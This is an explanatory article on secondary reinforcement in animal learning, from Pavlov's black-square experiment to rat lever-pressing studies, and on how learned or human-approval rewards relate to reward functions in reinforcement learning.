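# Secondary reinforcement: learned rewards in Pavlovian conditioning and as a replacement for explicit reward in machine learning

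## What a secondary reinforcer is and what it could replace

A secondary reinforcer, or conditioned reinforcer, is a once-neutral signal that has become rewarding to an animal because it regularly came before food or something else the animal already wanted. A dog trainer who says "good" a second before giving a biscuit is trying to turn the word into a secondary reinforcer. The idea comes from early twentieth-century research on animal learning, and since the 1950s computer scientists have applied it to machines that learn by trial and error.

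Much of the practical interest is in whether the dog keeps sitting for the word alone after the biscuits stop. If it does, the word has partly replaced the biscuit, at least for a time. Results from training studies are mixed on how far this happens. Dorey and Cox (2018), in *Function matters*, reviewed the few experiments that compared training with and without such a signal. In one, dogs learned to touch a traffic cone with their noses for food, and some heard a click before the food came. After the food stopped, dogs that still heard a click after each touch kept touching the cone for longer than dogs that got nothing. Two experiments with horses, one with a clicker and one with a buzzer, found no such difference.

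### Signals that predict, actions that produce

A dog in training learns in two ways. In Pavlovian learning, it learns that one event predicts another, as when a word is followed by a biscuit whatever the dog does. In instrumental learning, it learns that an action produces an event, as when sitting earns a biscuit. Trainers usually combine the two, while researchers take care to separate them in the laboratory.

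Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning have different terms for the same things. In Pavlovian terms, the biscuit is an unconditioned stimulus because it makes the dog salivate without any training. The word starts out neutral and becomes a conditioned stimulus once it also makes the dog salivate. In instrumental terms, the biscuit is a primary reinforcer, something that rewards or punishes without prior learning. The word is a secondary reinforcer if the dog will do something to hear it.

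Food, water, sex and pain are the standard primary reinforcers. People may have others. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, points out that very young children in every culture studied seek bonding and shared attention with adults, and takes this as evidence of innate social rewards. If so, some human approval may be rewarding from birth, without first being paired with a reward such as food.

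Experience also affects how much a primary reinforcer is worth. In a 1992 experiment that Rigoli describes, Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let one group eat its fill. When the lever delivered no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only after the lever delivered food again and they had eaten it while full.

A trainer's sharp "no" can work the other way, as a conditioned punisher, a once neutral signal that animals avoid producing because it was previously paired with something bad. For example, rats avoid pressing a lever if the press turns on a signal that used to come before an electric shock. Rigoli proposes that the absence of an expected event can also have this kind of effect, so that a signal for "no shock" can become rewarding and a signal for "no food" can become punishing. The evidence on missing food is thin, and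 rests mainly on a 2018 study in which pigeons preferred a food signal alone to a food signal plus a second signal that had meant no food. But it suggests that a "no" that reliably means no biscuit could be enough to discourage a dog.

Extinction is the loss of a learned response when a signal keeps occurring without the outcome it used to predict. If a dog keeps hearing "good" and no biscuit follows, it eventually stops responding to the word. Fernando, Murray and Milton (2013), in *The amygdala*, stress that the animal keeps the original memory and forms a second one, "word, no biscuit", which suppresses the first in the setting where the extinction took place. Pavlovian responses can therefore return when the animal meets the signal in a different chamber, or after some time has passed. Rigoli considers it an open question whether a signal's power to reward returns in the same way.

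### Evoking a response and earning a signal

In second-order conditioning, a new signal comes to evoke a response through pairing with an established conditioned stimulus, without food or shock. Suppose the dog already salivates at "good", and the trainer now flashes a light before saying the word, with no biscuits in these sessions. The dog may come to salivate at the light too. Pavlov's laboratory did this with a metronome and a black square. The dog does not have to do anything to make the signal appear.

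To demonstrate secondary reinforcement, a researcher must show that an animal will work for the signal. The usual method is the new-response test, described by Fernando and colleagues. The animal first hears a tone followed by food, then gets two levers it has never used. One lever sounds the tone, the other does nothing, and neither delivers food. If the animal presses the tone lever more, the tone is a secondary reinforcer. The action must be new so that food cannot have strengthened it beforehand, and the second lever controls for the animal pressing whatever is in front of it. Dorey and Cox describe another common method, used in the traffic-cone experiment, in which researchers train animals with food, stop giving the food, and compare how long the animals keep responding with and without the signal.

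One signal can pass both kinds of test. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe and colleagues (2017) trained rats for four days with one cue that was followed by two sucrose pellets, twelve times a day, and another that was followed by nothing. After this training, they presented a new cue before the sucrose cue. The rats later pressed a lever to produce the new cue, although it had never come directly before sucrose.

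In a companion experiment, the researchers reversed the order and paired the two cues before either had been associated with sucrose. The new cue then did not support lever pressing. Both procedures linked the new cue to the old cue and the old cue to sucrose, so this chain of associations was not sufficient. The new cue had to be followed by something that already had value.

### An agent that learns from reward

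Computer scientists study a similar situation with a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step, the agent picks an action using its policy, a rule that maps states to actions. A state is the information the agent has about its situation. The action leads to a new state and a number, the reward. The reward function sets this number, and so determines how good each event is in itself. Usually the designer writes the reward function, and learning changes only the policy and the agent's estimates.

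The agent's aim is to make the total of its future rewards as large as possible, which may mean passing up a small reward now. Later rewards usually count for less. If γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, then the total from time *t* onward is

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ·R(t+2) + γ²·R(t+3) + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the next step, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of the total discounted future reward from each state.

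An artificial dog has a reward function that gives 1 for the biscuit and 0 for everything else, including the word "good". When the dog sits, it hears the word on the next step and gets the biscuit one step later. Once it has learned this, the state of having just heard "good" has a value of 1 because the biscuit comes next, even though the word's own reward is 0. The state of having just sat down has a value of 0.9 because the biscuit is one step further away.

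The agent learns these values from experience. After each step it computes a prediction error, the difference between what it just found out and what its value function had predicted, and uses it to adjust the estimate. If the biscuits stop, the value of the word falls towards 0, but the reward function doesn't change.

### Why a designer would want a substitute

Many rewards come too rarely for an agent to learn much from them. The natural reward for a chess program is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, so the program makes dozens of moves with no feedback and then gets a single number for all of them. It has no direct way to tell which moves were responsible for the result. A maze with a reward only at the exit can be worse, because an agent that never reaches the exit has nothing to learn from.

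Animal trainers have a milder version of this problem. Dorey and Cox recount that the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in 1951 that a trainer often cannot deliver food the moment an animal does the right thing. He proposed using a sound instead, since an animal can hear it from many positions and distances, and advised trainers to start by giving food immediately after the sound.

Other rewards are hard to write down. Most people can tell a tidy kitchen from an untidy one, but few could give a household robot a formula for the difference. A rough formula can teach the wrong behavior. For example, a chess program rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces and lose the game. A person watching the robot can react often to what it does, without needing a formula. A positive or negative reaction used to train the agent is an approval signal. It seems to avoid both difficulties,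 provided that it can stand in for the reward the designer has in mind.

### Three senses of "replacing reward"

"Replacing the reward" can mean at least three things, and the trainer's "good" can illustrate them all.

The most modest use of a secondary reinforcer is bridging, in which a learned value covers the delay before the true reward, which stays in place. The biscuit is still the dog's only true reward, but the word "good" now has value too, so hearing it straight after sitting reinforces the sitting before the biscuit arrives. Some reinforcement learning programs work in a similar way. One part learns the value function, and the other chooses actions and learns from changes in the first part's estimates. Bridging needs a continuing supply of the true reward, because without biscuits the word gradually loses its value and stops reinforcing the sitting.

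Some psychologists doubt that secondary reinforcers strengthen behaviour in the way food is supposed to. Shahan (2010), in *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength*, finds it plausible that they instead act as signposts on the way to the primary reinforcer, partly because changes in secondary reinforcement appear not to affect how well a behaviour holds up against disruption.

Adoption is a bolder idea, in which the signal itself enters the reward function. Rigoli illustrates the difference with a fridge that yields a chocolate bar nine times in ten. If the reward function gives 10 to the chocolate and 0 to the fridge, a hungry person will still go to the fridge as a means of getting chocolate. With adoption, the person would want the fridge for its own sake. Rigoli suggests that evolution may have favoured this kind of shortcut because working out how every decision will eventually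 affect food or pain takes too much computation. In most circumstances, it is good enough to pursue money, or whatever else has usually led to food.

The main evidence for adoption comes from devaluation experiments, which make the primary reinforcer undesirable and test whether the signal keeps its value. In 2005 Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a cue came before sugar water, then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. The rats still pressed a lever to produce the cue. Rigoli concludes that they wanted the cue for its own sake.

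A more cautious reading is that an out-of-date entry in a value function could produce the same lever pressing, because the rats had not experienced the cue followed by the drink since coming to dislike it. Rigoli considers a related objection, that stored values by definition do not belong to the reward function, and calls it too strict because if animals can learn new ends at all, they would do so through stored values. Extinction is harder to reconcile with the rats fully adopting the cue as an end. An animal that wanted the cue for its own sake should go on wanting it without food, yet Rigoli accepts that such signals gradually stop motivating choice when they repeatedly appear alone. The rats may have adopted the cue only temporarily or partially.

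The remaining sense is replacement by design, where human approval is the only reward from the start. A person presses a button when the agent does well, and the program counts the press as reward. Where people cannot judge everything the agent does, a reward model, a network that predicts their judgements, can supply the reward. Approval did not start out neutral and gain its value by being paired with another reward, so it is a primary reinforcer for this agent, even if it is a secondary one for a dog.

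Only bridging and adoption are therefore secondary reinforcement in the strict sense, because in both the signal gained its value by coming before something that already had value. In replacement by design, approval takes the place of a formula that the designers could not or did not want to write. This approval predicts no further reward, so it can't lose its value the way a trainer's "good" does when the biscuits stop. The danger is that people approve of the wrong things, because the agent has no other reward to offset their mistake.

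## Pavlov's dogs and the black square

Ivan Pavlov, a Russian physiologist who measured learning in drops of saliva, was the first to describe second-order conditioning. The main example in his book of lectures, *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927), is an experiment by his colleague Frolov. The dog already salivated at the sound of a metronome and an electric bell, because both had become signals for food, but it did not salivate at a black square. Frolov held the square in front of the dog for 10 seconds, took it away, waited 15 seconds and then ran the metronome for 30 seconds without giving food. On the tenth showing, the dog produced 5½ drops of saliva in the 25 seconds between the square's appearance and the start of the metronome.

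That is a small response. In another experiment from the same lecture, a signal that had come directly before food drew 32 drops. Honey and Dwyer (2021) note in *Higher-Order Conditioning* that Pavlov called second-order responses "in most cases very weak". Researchers have since found the effect in many species, including goldfish, pigeons, rats and fruit flies, but there are relatively few demonstrations in humans, according to Busquets-Garcia and Holmes (2022) in an editorial also titled *Higher-Order Conditioning*.

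### Timing and limits

The gap between the square and the metronome was essential. Pavlov's laboratory found that a new stimulus of medium strength had to end at least ten seconds before the old one began, and a stronger one had to end earlier still.

With food, the laboratory never got beyond the second order, because it could not use a signal like the square to train a third signal. Electric shock allowed one more step. Foursikov, another colleague, trained a dog to take a touch on its hind paw as a signal for a shock to its front paw. Foursikov then paired the sound of bubbling water with the touch, and a tone with the bubbling. The dog came to react defensively to the tone too, though more slowly and weakly than to the bubbling or the touch. Many attempts to add a fourth signal failed.

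Foursikov maintained these reflexes for over a year with what Pavlov calls "appropriate reinforcement". Some upkeep of this kind is hard to avoid, because a learned signal weakens when it is repeated without food. During one lecture, Pavlov repeatedly ran a metronome that a dog associated with food, but gave no food. The dog's response fell to 3 drops of saliva, then recovered to 6 after a 23-minute rest. Frolov also sounded the metronome without food every time he showed the square, so the training weakened the signal it depended on.

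If the two stimuli overlapped, the new one usually came to suppress salivation instead. Suppose a dog gets food after a metronome, but never when a whistle accompanies the metronome. The dog gradually stops salivating at the combination but still salivates at the metronome alone. The whistle has become a conditioned inhibitor, a signal that suppresses a learned response. Pavlov describes a test by Leporsky in which a touch on the skin had become an inhibitor for a rotating object that signaled food. When Leporsky added the touch to a flashing lamp, another food signal that it had never accompanied, the dog's saliva fell almost to zero on the first try.

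Both procedures combine a new stimulus with an old food signal and withhold the food, so the dog could learn either that the new stimulus leads to something good or that it means no food this time. Pavlov suggested, without insisting on it, that the outcome depended on whether a trace of the new stimulus was still active in the brain when the old one began. If it was, the two fused into a compound that was never followed by food. If the trace had faded, the two stayed separate, and the metronome could reinforce the square as food had reinforced the metronome. This would explain why a loud car horn became an inhibitor even when it stopped ten seconds before the metronome started, since a strong stimulus should leave a longer trace.

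One dog seemed to learn both that a metronome signaled acid and that it canceled another signal for acid. Kasherininova had taught the dog that a touch on the skin meant acid in the mouth, and then combined the touch with a metronome and left out the acid. The touch alone drew 29 drops of saliva in a minute, but the combination drew only 3. After 34 combinations, the metronome alone drew 8 drops, though it had drawn none before the experiment. Pavlov had rarely seen this, but suspected that a weak, passing version might be common.

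Later experiments support that suspicion and suggest that the number of pairings matters as well as the timing. *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* (Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues, 2022) describes a fear experiment with rats in which 20 overlapping pairings favoured inhibition. After 100 pairings, the new cue had become an inhibitor whether or not it overlapped with the old one. Busquets-Garcia and Holmes summarise an experiment by Muñiz-Diez and colleagues in which a new cue first evoked a response, then lost its effect and finally became an inhibitor. Frolov's square would probably have lost its effect too if the showings had continued without food. A prediction-error learning algorithm can show a similar rise and fall, because the new signal draws its value from an old one that is losing value.

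### What the square did not show

The dog had come to salivate at the black square, but this does not show that the dog would have worked to see it, as rats in later experiments did for a second-order cue.

The word "secondary" makes the two findings easy to confuse. Pavlov used "secondary conditioned reflexes" for responses like the dog's salivation at the square. Over the following two decades, American psychologists came to use "secondary reinforcement" for signals that strengthen actions. B. F. Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938) described rats that pressed a lever just for the click of a food dispenser, and Clark Hull's *Principles of Behavior* (1943) made secondary reinforcement a formal part of a theory of learning. Hull explained Pavlovian and instrumental learning by the same principle, so he had little reason to distinguish a metronome that trains salivation from a click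 that trains lever pressing. Skinner came to prefer "conditioned reinforcer", and both terms are still used.

Frolov's experiment also lacked a comparison group. A dog that expects food in the laboratory may become excitable enough to salivate at almost anything. Frolov knew that the dog did not salivate at the square beforehand, but the dog may have become more excitable in general during the experiment.

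Rescorla (1967) argued in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures* that the comparison groups researchers later added were also flawed. In a popular design, control animals got the same signals and food as the experimental animals, but the signals and food never came close together. The control animals could learn that the signal meant no food was coming, which would make it an inhibitor. Researchers comparing the two groups would then overestimate how much the experimental animals had learned to associate the signal with food.

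Rescorla proposed presenting the signal and the food at independent, random times. A few pairings would occur by chance, but the signal would carry no information about the food. On this view, learning depends on how two probabilities compare:

- If P(food | signal) is greater than P(food | no signal), the signal predicts food.
- If the two are equal, the signal is irrelevant to food.
- If P(food | signal) is smaller, the signal predicts that food will not come.

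An experiment on second-order conditioning needs at least two comparison groups, because the response to the new signal should depend both on the old signal's pairing with food or shock and on the new signal's pairing with the old one. Rizley and Rescorla included both groups in a 1972 experiment on fear in rats. Szakmary (1979), in *Second-order conditioning of the conditioned emotional response*, repeated the experiment with 80 rats and added more groups. The rats pressed a bar for food, and pressed less when frightened. For the main group, a flashing light came just before a shock on each of 16 trials. Then, on eight trials over two days, a noise came before the light, with no shock.

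On the first of those days, the noise slowed bar pressing about as much in rats that had never learned to connect the light with shock as in rats that had. The flashing light had greatly reduced bar pressing even before any training, so some of the fear of the noise was ordinary conditioning, with the light itself as the unpleasant event. On the second day, rats that had learned that the light meant shock became more afraid of the noise, while the others lost their fear of it.

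Rescorla worried that unpaired controls might learn "light means no shock", which would distort the comparison. Szakmary found no sign of this. Rats that had received the light and shock at separate times reacted to the noise much like rats that had received neither. Szakmary did find second-order fear, but it was weaker than Rizley and Rescorla had found. Frolov's report offers no similar way to tell how much of the 5½ drops came from the metronome's history with food.

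### What the animal connects the new signal with

Suppose a rat learns that a light means food, and then that a click means the light. If the click alone now excites the rat, the rat could have associated the click with several things. Researchers can separate the main possibilities after training by extinguishing the response to the light, or by devaluing the food and leaving the light alone.

| What the click is connected with | Response to the click after extinction of the light | Response to the click after devaluation of the food |
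|---|---|---|
| The light, and through it the food | Weaker | Weaker |
| A memory of the food | Unchanged | Weaker |
| A response or a motivational state | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Rizley and Rescorla paired a light with shock, paired a second cue with the light, and then extinguished the rats' fear of the light by presenting it without shock. The rats still feared the second cue. According to *Study 5* (1997), a University of Alberta course handout, the extinction had no effect on this fear.

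The same experimenters also reversed the order of training, pairing the two cues before either had any connection with shock. Extinguishing fear of the light then also reduced fear of the other cue. The extinction procedure was evidently strong enough to reduce fear that depended on the light, which makes the survival of second-order fear more convincing. Honey and Dwyer, however, point to reversed-order experiments in which the other cue remained effective after extinction.

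Pavlov reports that extinguishing one conditioned reflex often weakened others, especially weak ones. In a dog with three signals for acid, extinguishing the response to a metronome also abolished the response to a touch and reduced the response to a buzzer. Second-order reflexes are weak, so extinguishing another reflex should have weakened them too. But the effect may have been temporary, because Pavlov found that well-established reflexes recovered on their own after extinction, sometimes within minutes.

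Holland and Rescorla extended the work to food in two papers in 1975. *SSCC TD*, a paper on a learning algorithm, describes the design of one experiment and simulates its results. The rats received a light with two food pellets on 84 trials, then 16 presentations each of a click and the light. One comparison group received the light and food unpaired, and another received the click and light unpaired. In the companion study, which used 40 pairings over four days, Holland and Rescorla devalued the food after training. The rats stopped responding to the cue that had come before food, but continued to respond to the second-order cue. The second-order response also persisted after extinction of the first cue.

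Rigoli takes the result to mean that the second-order cue had become a reward in its own right, more independent of food than the cue that trained it. This is plausible, but the devaluation tests measured Pavlovian responses, and Rigoli acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether animals will work for a second-order cue after the food has lost its value. An out-of-date stored value could also explain the response, as with Parkinson's rats. This independence would help a dog trainer if a second-order signal still excited a dog that had eaten its fill. The drawback is that the signal might also excite a dog whose biscuits had made it sick.

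Rizley and Rescorla concluded that the rat connects the new cue directly with a response. A 1977 experiment by Holland, which Gostolupce and colleagues describe, is evidence against the simplest version of this idea. Rats tend to rear up when a light signals food and jerk their heads when a sound does. When Holland paired a new sound with a light that already signaled food, the rats mainly jerked their heads at the sound. If they had connected the sound with their response to the light, they should have reared up.

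Gostolupce and colleagues therefore favour an explanation based on a motivational state, such as the fear caused by shock or the excitement caused by food. On this account, devaluation leaves the second-order response intact because the animal has connected the cue with a state it was in during training and does not need to think of the food. Rescorla found similar evidence with an unpleasant event in 1973, when he trained rats with a loud noise and then got them used to it. The rats still responded to the second-order cue. *The Basolateral Amygdala*, a review of research on threat learning, also interprets such results as evidence for a motivational state.

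Recordings from the brain fit this account but do not settle it. *Parabrachial Calca neurons mediate second-order conditioning* tracked mouse neurons that at first responded only to an unpleasant event. After training, 41.2% of them responded strongly to the second-order cue. Suppressing these neurons while the mice learned about that cue made the mice less afraid of it later. The neurons may carry something like a general alarm, but neurons representing the specific unpleasant event could behave the same way.

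Researchers disagree about how specific the state is. Stanhope trained pigeons that were both hungry and thirsty with one light for food and another for water, and the birds pecked harder at the food light. Stanhope then paired a new light with each of these, and the birds pecked both new lights equally hard. *Hierarchical architecture of dopaminergic circuits enables second-order conditioning in Drosophila* proposes that flies, too, associate a second-order cue with a general positive value shared by several kinds of reward. But Winterbauer and Balleine found in 2005 that rats' responses to second-order cues depended on whether the rats were hungry or thirsty, so the cues seem to retain some information about the original reward, at least in rats.

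Honey and Dwyer think a chain through the light may still be possible. In their model, HeiDI, animals form links in both directions between any two paired stimuli. On each trial, the link from the click to the light changes by

ΔV = α(click) × [c·α(light) − ΣV]

Here α is how intense a stimulus seems to the animal, ΣV is the total strength of the links from all the stimuli present to the light, and c is a constant equal to 1 in units of V. The link grows quickly at first and then levels off as ΣV approaches its limit.

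In the model, a remembered light is also fainter than a real one. During extinction, the rat learns that a bright light no longer brings food, and this learning may only partly apply to the fainter light that the click later brings to mind. Honey and Dwyer support this with experiments that left a gap between the first cue and the food or shock. The gap usually weakens the response to that cue but strengthens the response to the second-order cue. A simple chain predicts the reverse. In HeiDI, the fading trace of the first cue resembles the faint memory that the second-order cue evokes, so what the animal learned about one applies better to the other. The devaluation results are harder for the model to explain, because a chain that ends in food should weaken when the food loses its appeal.

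Small changes in the procedure can make the second-order response depend on the first cue. Extinguishing that cue weakens the response if the two cues were presented at the same time. It can also do so if both cues belong to the same sense, as when pigeons learned to peck a white light for grain and then a blue light that came before the white one. *Cortical Contributions to Higher-Order Conditioning* adds that long experience with the first cue can undo the effect of presenting the two together. The result also depends on which response is measured. Gostolupce and colleagues report that, after extinction of a light, rats still approached the food cup when they heard a sound that had come before the light in training, but no longer reared. The rats had apparently also learned about the light, but this did not control their approach to the food cup.

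Giving food during the second stage also changes what the animal learns. Holland compared rats that received food after each pairing of the new and old cues with rats that did not. The rats that received food responded more to the new cue during training, but less when tested after eating their fill. They had probably connected the new cue with the food itself. A trainer who keeps giving a biscuit after each new signal may therefore get a stronger response, but one that depends more on whether the dog still wants the biscuit.

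## Rats that press a lever for a signal

Frolov's dog could not make the black square appear. To test whether an animal will work for a signal, researchers have mostly used rats and levers, and what they can conclude depends on when they introduce the lever.

### Why the action must be new

In 1938 Bugelski trained rats to press a lever that delivered a food pellet and a click together, and then cut off the food. Some rats still got the click when they pressed, while others got nothing. The rats that got the click kept pressing for longer, which suggests that the click had become rewarding. But González, Seitz and colleagues (2021), in *Elements of a Compound Elicit Little Conditioned Reinforcement*, point out that a lever that clicks is more like the lever the rats had trained on. These rats may have kept pressing because less had changed, even if the click wasn't rewarding. The same objection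 applies to the traffic-cone experiment with dogs.

The new-response test avoids this problem by keeping the lever out of the chamber until training is over. A typical version has four steps:

1. Hungry rats learn to collect food from a cup. The chamber has no levers.
2. One sound comes before food many times. Another sound, the control, comes just as often without food.
3. The researchers take away the food cup and put in two levers.
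4. Pressing one lever plays the food sound for a second or two. Pressing the other plays the control sound. Neither lever ever delivers food.

The rats have no old routine to continue, so Bugelski's problem does not arise. A control sound is a better comparison than a lever that does nothing, because a rat might press just because it likes making something happen.

### Predicting food is not enough

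Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum ran this test on 37 hungry rats for *Preconditioned cues have no value*. Each rat heard four ten-second sounds, arranged in two pairs. For one rat, a white noise might come before a tone and a clicker before a siren, 12 times each. In separate sessions, sucrose followed the tone but not the siren. In one experiment, 15 rats had the sucrose sessions first and then heard the pairs. In the other, 22 rats heard the pairs first, when none of the sounds had been linked to sucrose.

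Every rat then had two half-hour lever tests. In one, pressing a lever played two seconds of the noise or the clicker. In the other, it played the tone or the siren. Afterwards, the researchers removed the levers, put the food cup back and measured how long the rats searched it during each sound.

| Sound | What it came before in training | Lever pressing | Searching the food cup |
|---|---|---|---|
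| Tone | Sucrose | More than for the siren | More than during the siren |
| Noise (15 rats) | The tone, which already meant sucrose | More than for the clicker | More than during the clicker |
| Noise (22 rats) | The tone, which did not yet mean anything | No more than for the clicker | More than during the clicker |

The rats in the last row would not press a lever to hear the noise, even though they had learned that it led to the tone. In the food-cup test, they searched for food when they heard the noise, so they had connected the noise with the tone and the tone with food. An animal can therefore learn that a signal predicts food without finding the signal rewarding.

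Somewhat surprisingly, the noise had to come directly before something that already had value. If the noise made the rats think of sucrose, and they wanted it, the noise might have gained some of the sucrose's value. Apparently the rats did not make that connection automatically, or at least did not act on it when they had a lever.

The evidence that rats will work for a second-order cue is weaker than it looks in the table. In a comment published with *Preconditioned cues have no value*, a reviewer objected that the statistical analysis combined the noise with the tone and compared them with the two control sounds together, so a strong preference for the tone could hide a weak one for the noise. The researchers did compare the noise directly with the clicker in the food-cup test with 22 rats, and they still found a difference. For the lever test with 15 rats, they reported only the combined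 result and that the two preferences did not differ detectably.

A signal may sometimes become rewarding even when the event after it seems worthless. In *Higher-Order Conditioning With Simultaneous and Backward Conditioned Stimulus*, Prével and Krebs (2021) describe an experiment in which one cue came after the reward instead of before it and evoked no response. A new cue that came before the first cue still became an effective secondary reinforcer. Prével and Krebs think that subjects in such experiments learn the order of events and work out when the reward should come. Unlike the tone for Sharpe's 22 rats, however, the first cue had followed a real reward before the new cue was introduced.

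The lever result also matters for research on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that many researchers associate with errors in predicting reward. Dopamine neurons respond to cues like the noise. Some researchers had proposed that such cues gain value during the sucrose training, which would explain the response. Sharpe and colleagues found no sign of this value, and suggest that the neurons may respond to errors in predicting what will happen rather than how good it will be.

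### Part of a signal may be worth nothing

A signal that comes directly before food can also fail to reward lever pressing if the animal gets only part of it. González and colleagues trained 24 rats with a sound and a flashing light that came on together for ten seconds, followed by a sucrose pellet. The rats had 32 of these trials a day for four days. They were then given a lever, and those that got both the sound and the light for pressing it pressed a lot. Rats that got only the sound pressed no more than a comparison group that got a sound that had never come before food.

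The rats may have learned the combination as a single thing, so the sound alone seemed different to them. Or the light may have been more noticeable than the sound, so they learned mostly about the light. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers suggest repeating it with two sounds or two lights.

The form of the signal seems to matter too. *Correction* (2014), which amends a figure in a study of rats trained with a lever and a sound together, shows that the rats worked harder to see the lever than to hear the sound. The difference was largest in sign-trackers, which tend to approach the signal. Goal-trackers, which tend to go to where food arrives, worked less for the lever. The two types did not differ in how hard they worked for the sound.

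If dogs learn the same way and a trainer always says "good" while reaching for a biscuit, the word may have little effect without the movement.

### After the food has made the rat sick

In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) found that rats kept pressing for a cue after they no longer wanted the sugar water it had signalled. They used the lithium chloride procedure described earlier. If the rats had been pressing only because they expected sugar water to follow, they should have stopped.

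Burke, Franz and colleagues found the same with flavoured pellets in their 2007 paper *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*. Rats first learned that a cue came before the pellets. Some then ate the pellets in their home cages and were injected straight afterwards with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After two or three rounds of this, they refused the pellets. A comparison group received the pellets and the injections on different days and kept eating the pellets. Both groups later worked more for the food cue than for a control cue, with no detectable difference between them. The main experiment used only 11 rats, too few to rule out a modest effect, but the healthy rats in a follow-up experiment showed the same pattern.

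Devaluation does change other responses to the same kind of cue. As the title of *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) indicates, rats remain attracted to a food cue after the food has lost its value, but they search less at the food site.

Burke and colleagues also wanted to know whether a signal could be rewarding purely because it brings a specific food to mind. They used a procedure called transreinforcer blocking, which relies on two foods that rats like equally. Suppose one light comes before banana pellets and another before grape pellets. The researchers then add a new sound to each light and give banana pellets after both combinations. The rat already expects banana pellets after the first light, so the sound added to it provides no new information. The sound added to the grape light comes with a change of flavour, but the food is as good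 as the rat expected. This sound should therefore become linked to the taste of banana without gaining much of the general good feeling that food produces.

The rats worked about as hard for this flavour sound as for an ordinary food cue, and harder than for the sound that added no new information. Only five rats took part, so the comparison with the ordinary cue is rough. But in a related experiment, devaluing the pellets eliminated pressing for the flavour sound, so rats evidently worked for it only as long as they wanted the food.

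In that experiment, published in *Nature* in 2008, the group also tested rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes. These rats pressed normally for an ordinary food cue but not for the flavour sound. Rigoli concludes that the orbitofrontal cortex helps animals connect a cue with a particular food but does not store the cue's value. Damage centred on the basolateral amygdala, a region deeper in the brain, had a broader effect. Rats with this damage learned to expect food after the ordinary cue but did not press more for that cue than for a control cue. The damage often extended into a neighbouring part of the amygdala, so it is not certain which part was responsible.

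An ordinary food cue can therefore be rewarding in two ways. It reminds the rat of a particular food, and it has a more general value that does not depend on whether the rat still wants that food. The general value would explain why devaluing the food does not reduce the pressing.

The flavour sound and Sharpe's noise both made rats think of food, but only the flavour sound was rewarding. One difference is that the flavour sound had come directly before pellets, while the noise had come before a tone that was still meaningless.

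### Signals for shock and safety

Rigoli's example of a conditioned punisher, the shock signal that rats avoid producing, comes from a 1997 experiment by Killcross and colleagues. In a later gambling experiment by Pittig and colleagues, people avoided options that paid money but also produced a signal they associated with punishment.

A test of whether the signal itself is a conditioned punisher should leave out the shock, just as the new-response test leaves out food. Some procedures that researchers call "conditioned punishment" include the shock. In *Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex Regulates Instrumental Conditioned Punishment, but not Pavlovian Conditioned Fear*, rats could earn pellets from either of two levers. One lever also sometimes produced a cue that ended in a shock, and the other sometimes produced a cue that ended without one. A rat could therefore avoid the first lever because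 of the shock, even if the cue itself was not unpleasant.

Rigoli's evidence that animals avoid such signals for their own sake is also indirect. It comes from second-order fear, which survived in Rizley and Rescorla's rats after the original signal stopped frightening them. Those rats showed fear of the second signal but had no chance to avoid producing it.

Researchers have tested signals for the absence of shock more directly. Rats can learn to press a lever to prevent a shock, but it is not obvious what rewards them, because nothing happens when they succeed. According to one old theory, anything that regularly follows a successful press becomes a safety signal, and this signal rewards the pressing.

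Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014), in *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, gave rats two levers that prevented shock equally well. Pressing one also played a five-second sound. The rats pressed this lever more, even after the researchers turned off the shocks. When the researchers moved the sound to the other lever, the rats' preference began to follow it, although the difference was not statistically clear until the researchers moved the sound back.

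The sound also seemed to reduce fear. In another experiment, the researchers removed the sound but kept the few seconds of safety after each successful press. The rats then made fewer presses that prevented shock and more unnecessary presses during the safe period.

*Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* describes five similar experiments with people. In two of them, participants worked more when their response produced a safety signal than when it produced nothing, but they might have preferred any signal to none. The difference disappeared when the comparison was a new signal that looked similar, and returned when the new signal differed in both colour and shape. The paper therefore suggests that the reward value of a safety signal spreads easily to similar signals.

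### Is the signal a goal?

Rigoli's argument that a signal can become an end in itself starts from a theory of how animals plan. The animal combines its reward function with beliefs about what leads to what, which Rigoli calls the transition function. If a press produces a tone and the tone leads to food, then the press is worth

value of press = own value of tone + value of food

leaving aside delay and uncertainty. If the tone is only a means, its own value is 0, and the press becomes worthless when the food does. Because Parkinson's rats kept pressing, Rigoli concludes that the tone's own value was greater than 0.

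Rigoli proposes that this happens in two steps. During Pavlovian training, the tone acquires a stored value. When the animal later makes a decision, this value becomes part of the reward function it uses to plan.

Rigoli compares this planning shortcut to the way computer programs divide a long task into subgoals and plan only as far as the next one. A rat that wants the tone can plan to get it and ignore what comes after. The devaluation experiments also show the drawback of this shortcut, since rats work for a signal that leads to food they would refuse to eat.

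Rigoli admits several gaps in the evidence. Lever pressing for food tends to resist devaluation only after long training, and nobody has tested whether the same is true of pressing for a signal. Burke's rats had 15 to 22 days of Pavlovian training, so the value of a signal that an animal has met only a few times might depend much more on the value of the food. Researchers have rarely tested mathematical models of Pavlovian learning on animals that work for a signal, and most of these models do not separate a signal's own value from the value of the food it predicts. No one has yet shown that animals seek a safety signal for its own sake.

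A reward can also strengthen an action without being the animal's goal. If each tone makes the rat a little more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, the rat will press more and more, even if it never presses in order to hear the tone. Devaluing the food would not affect this habit as long as the tone kept its stored value. Researchers cannot use the new-response test to tell such a habit from a plan, because every press produces the tone.

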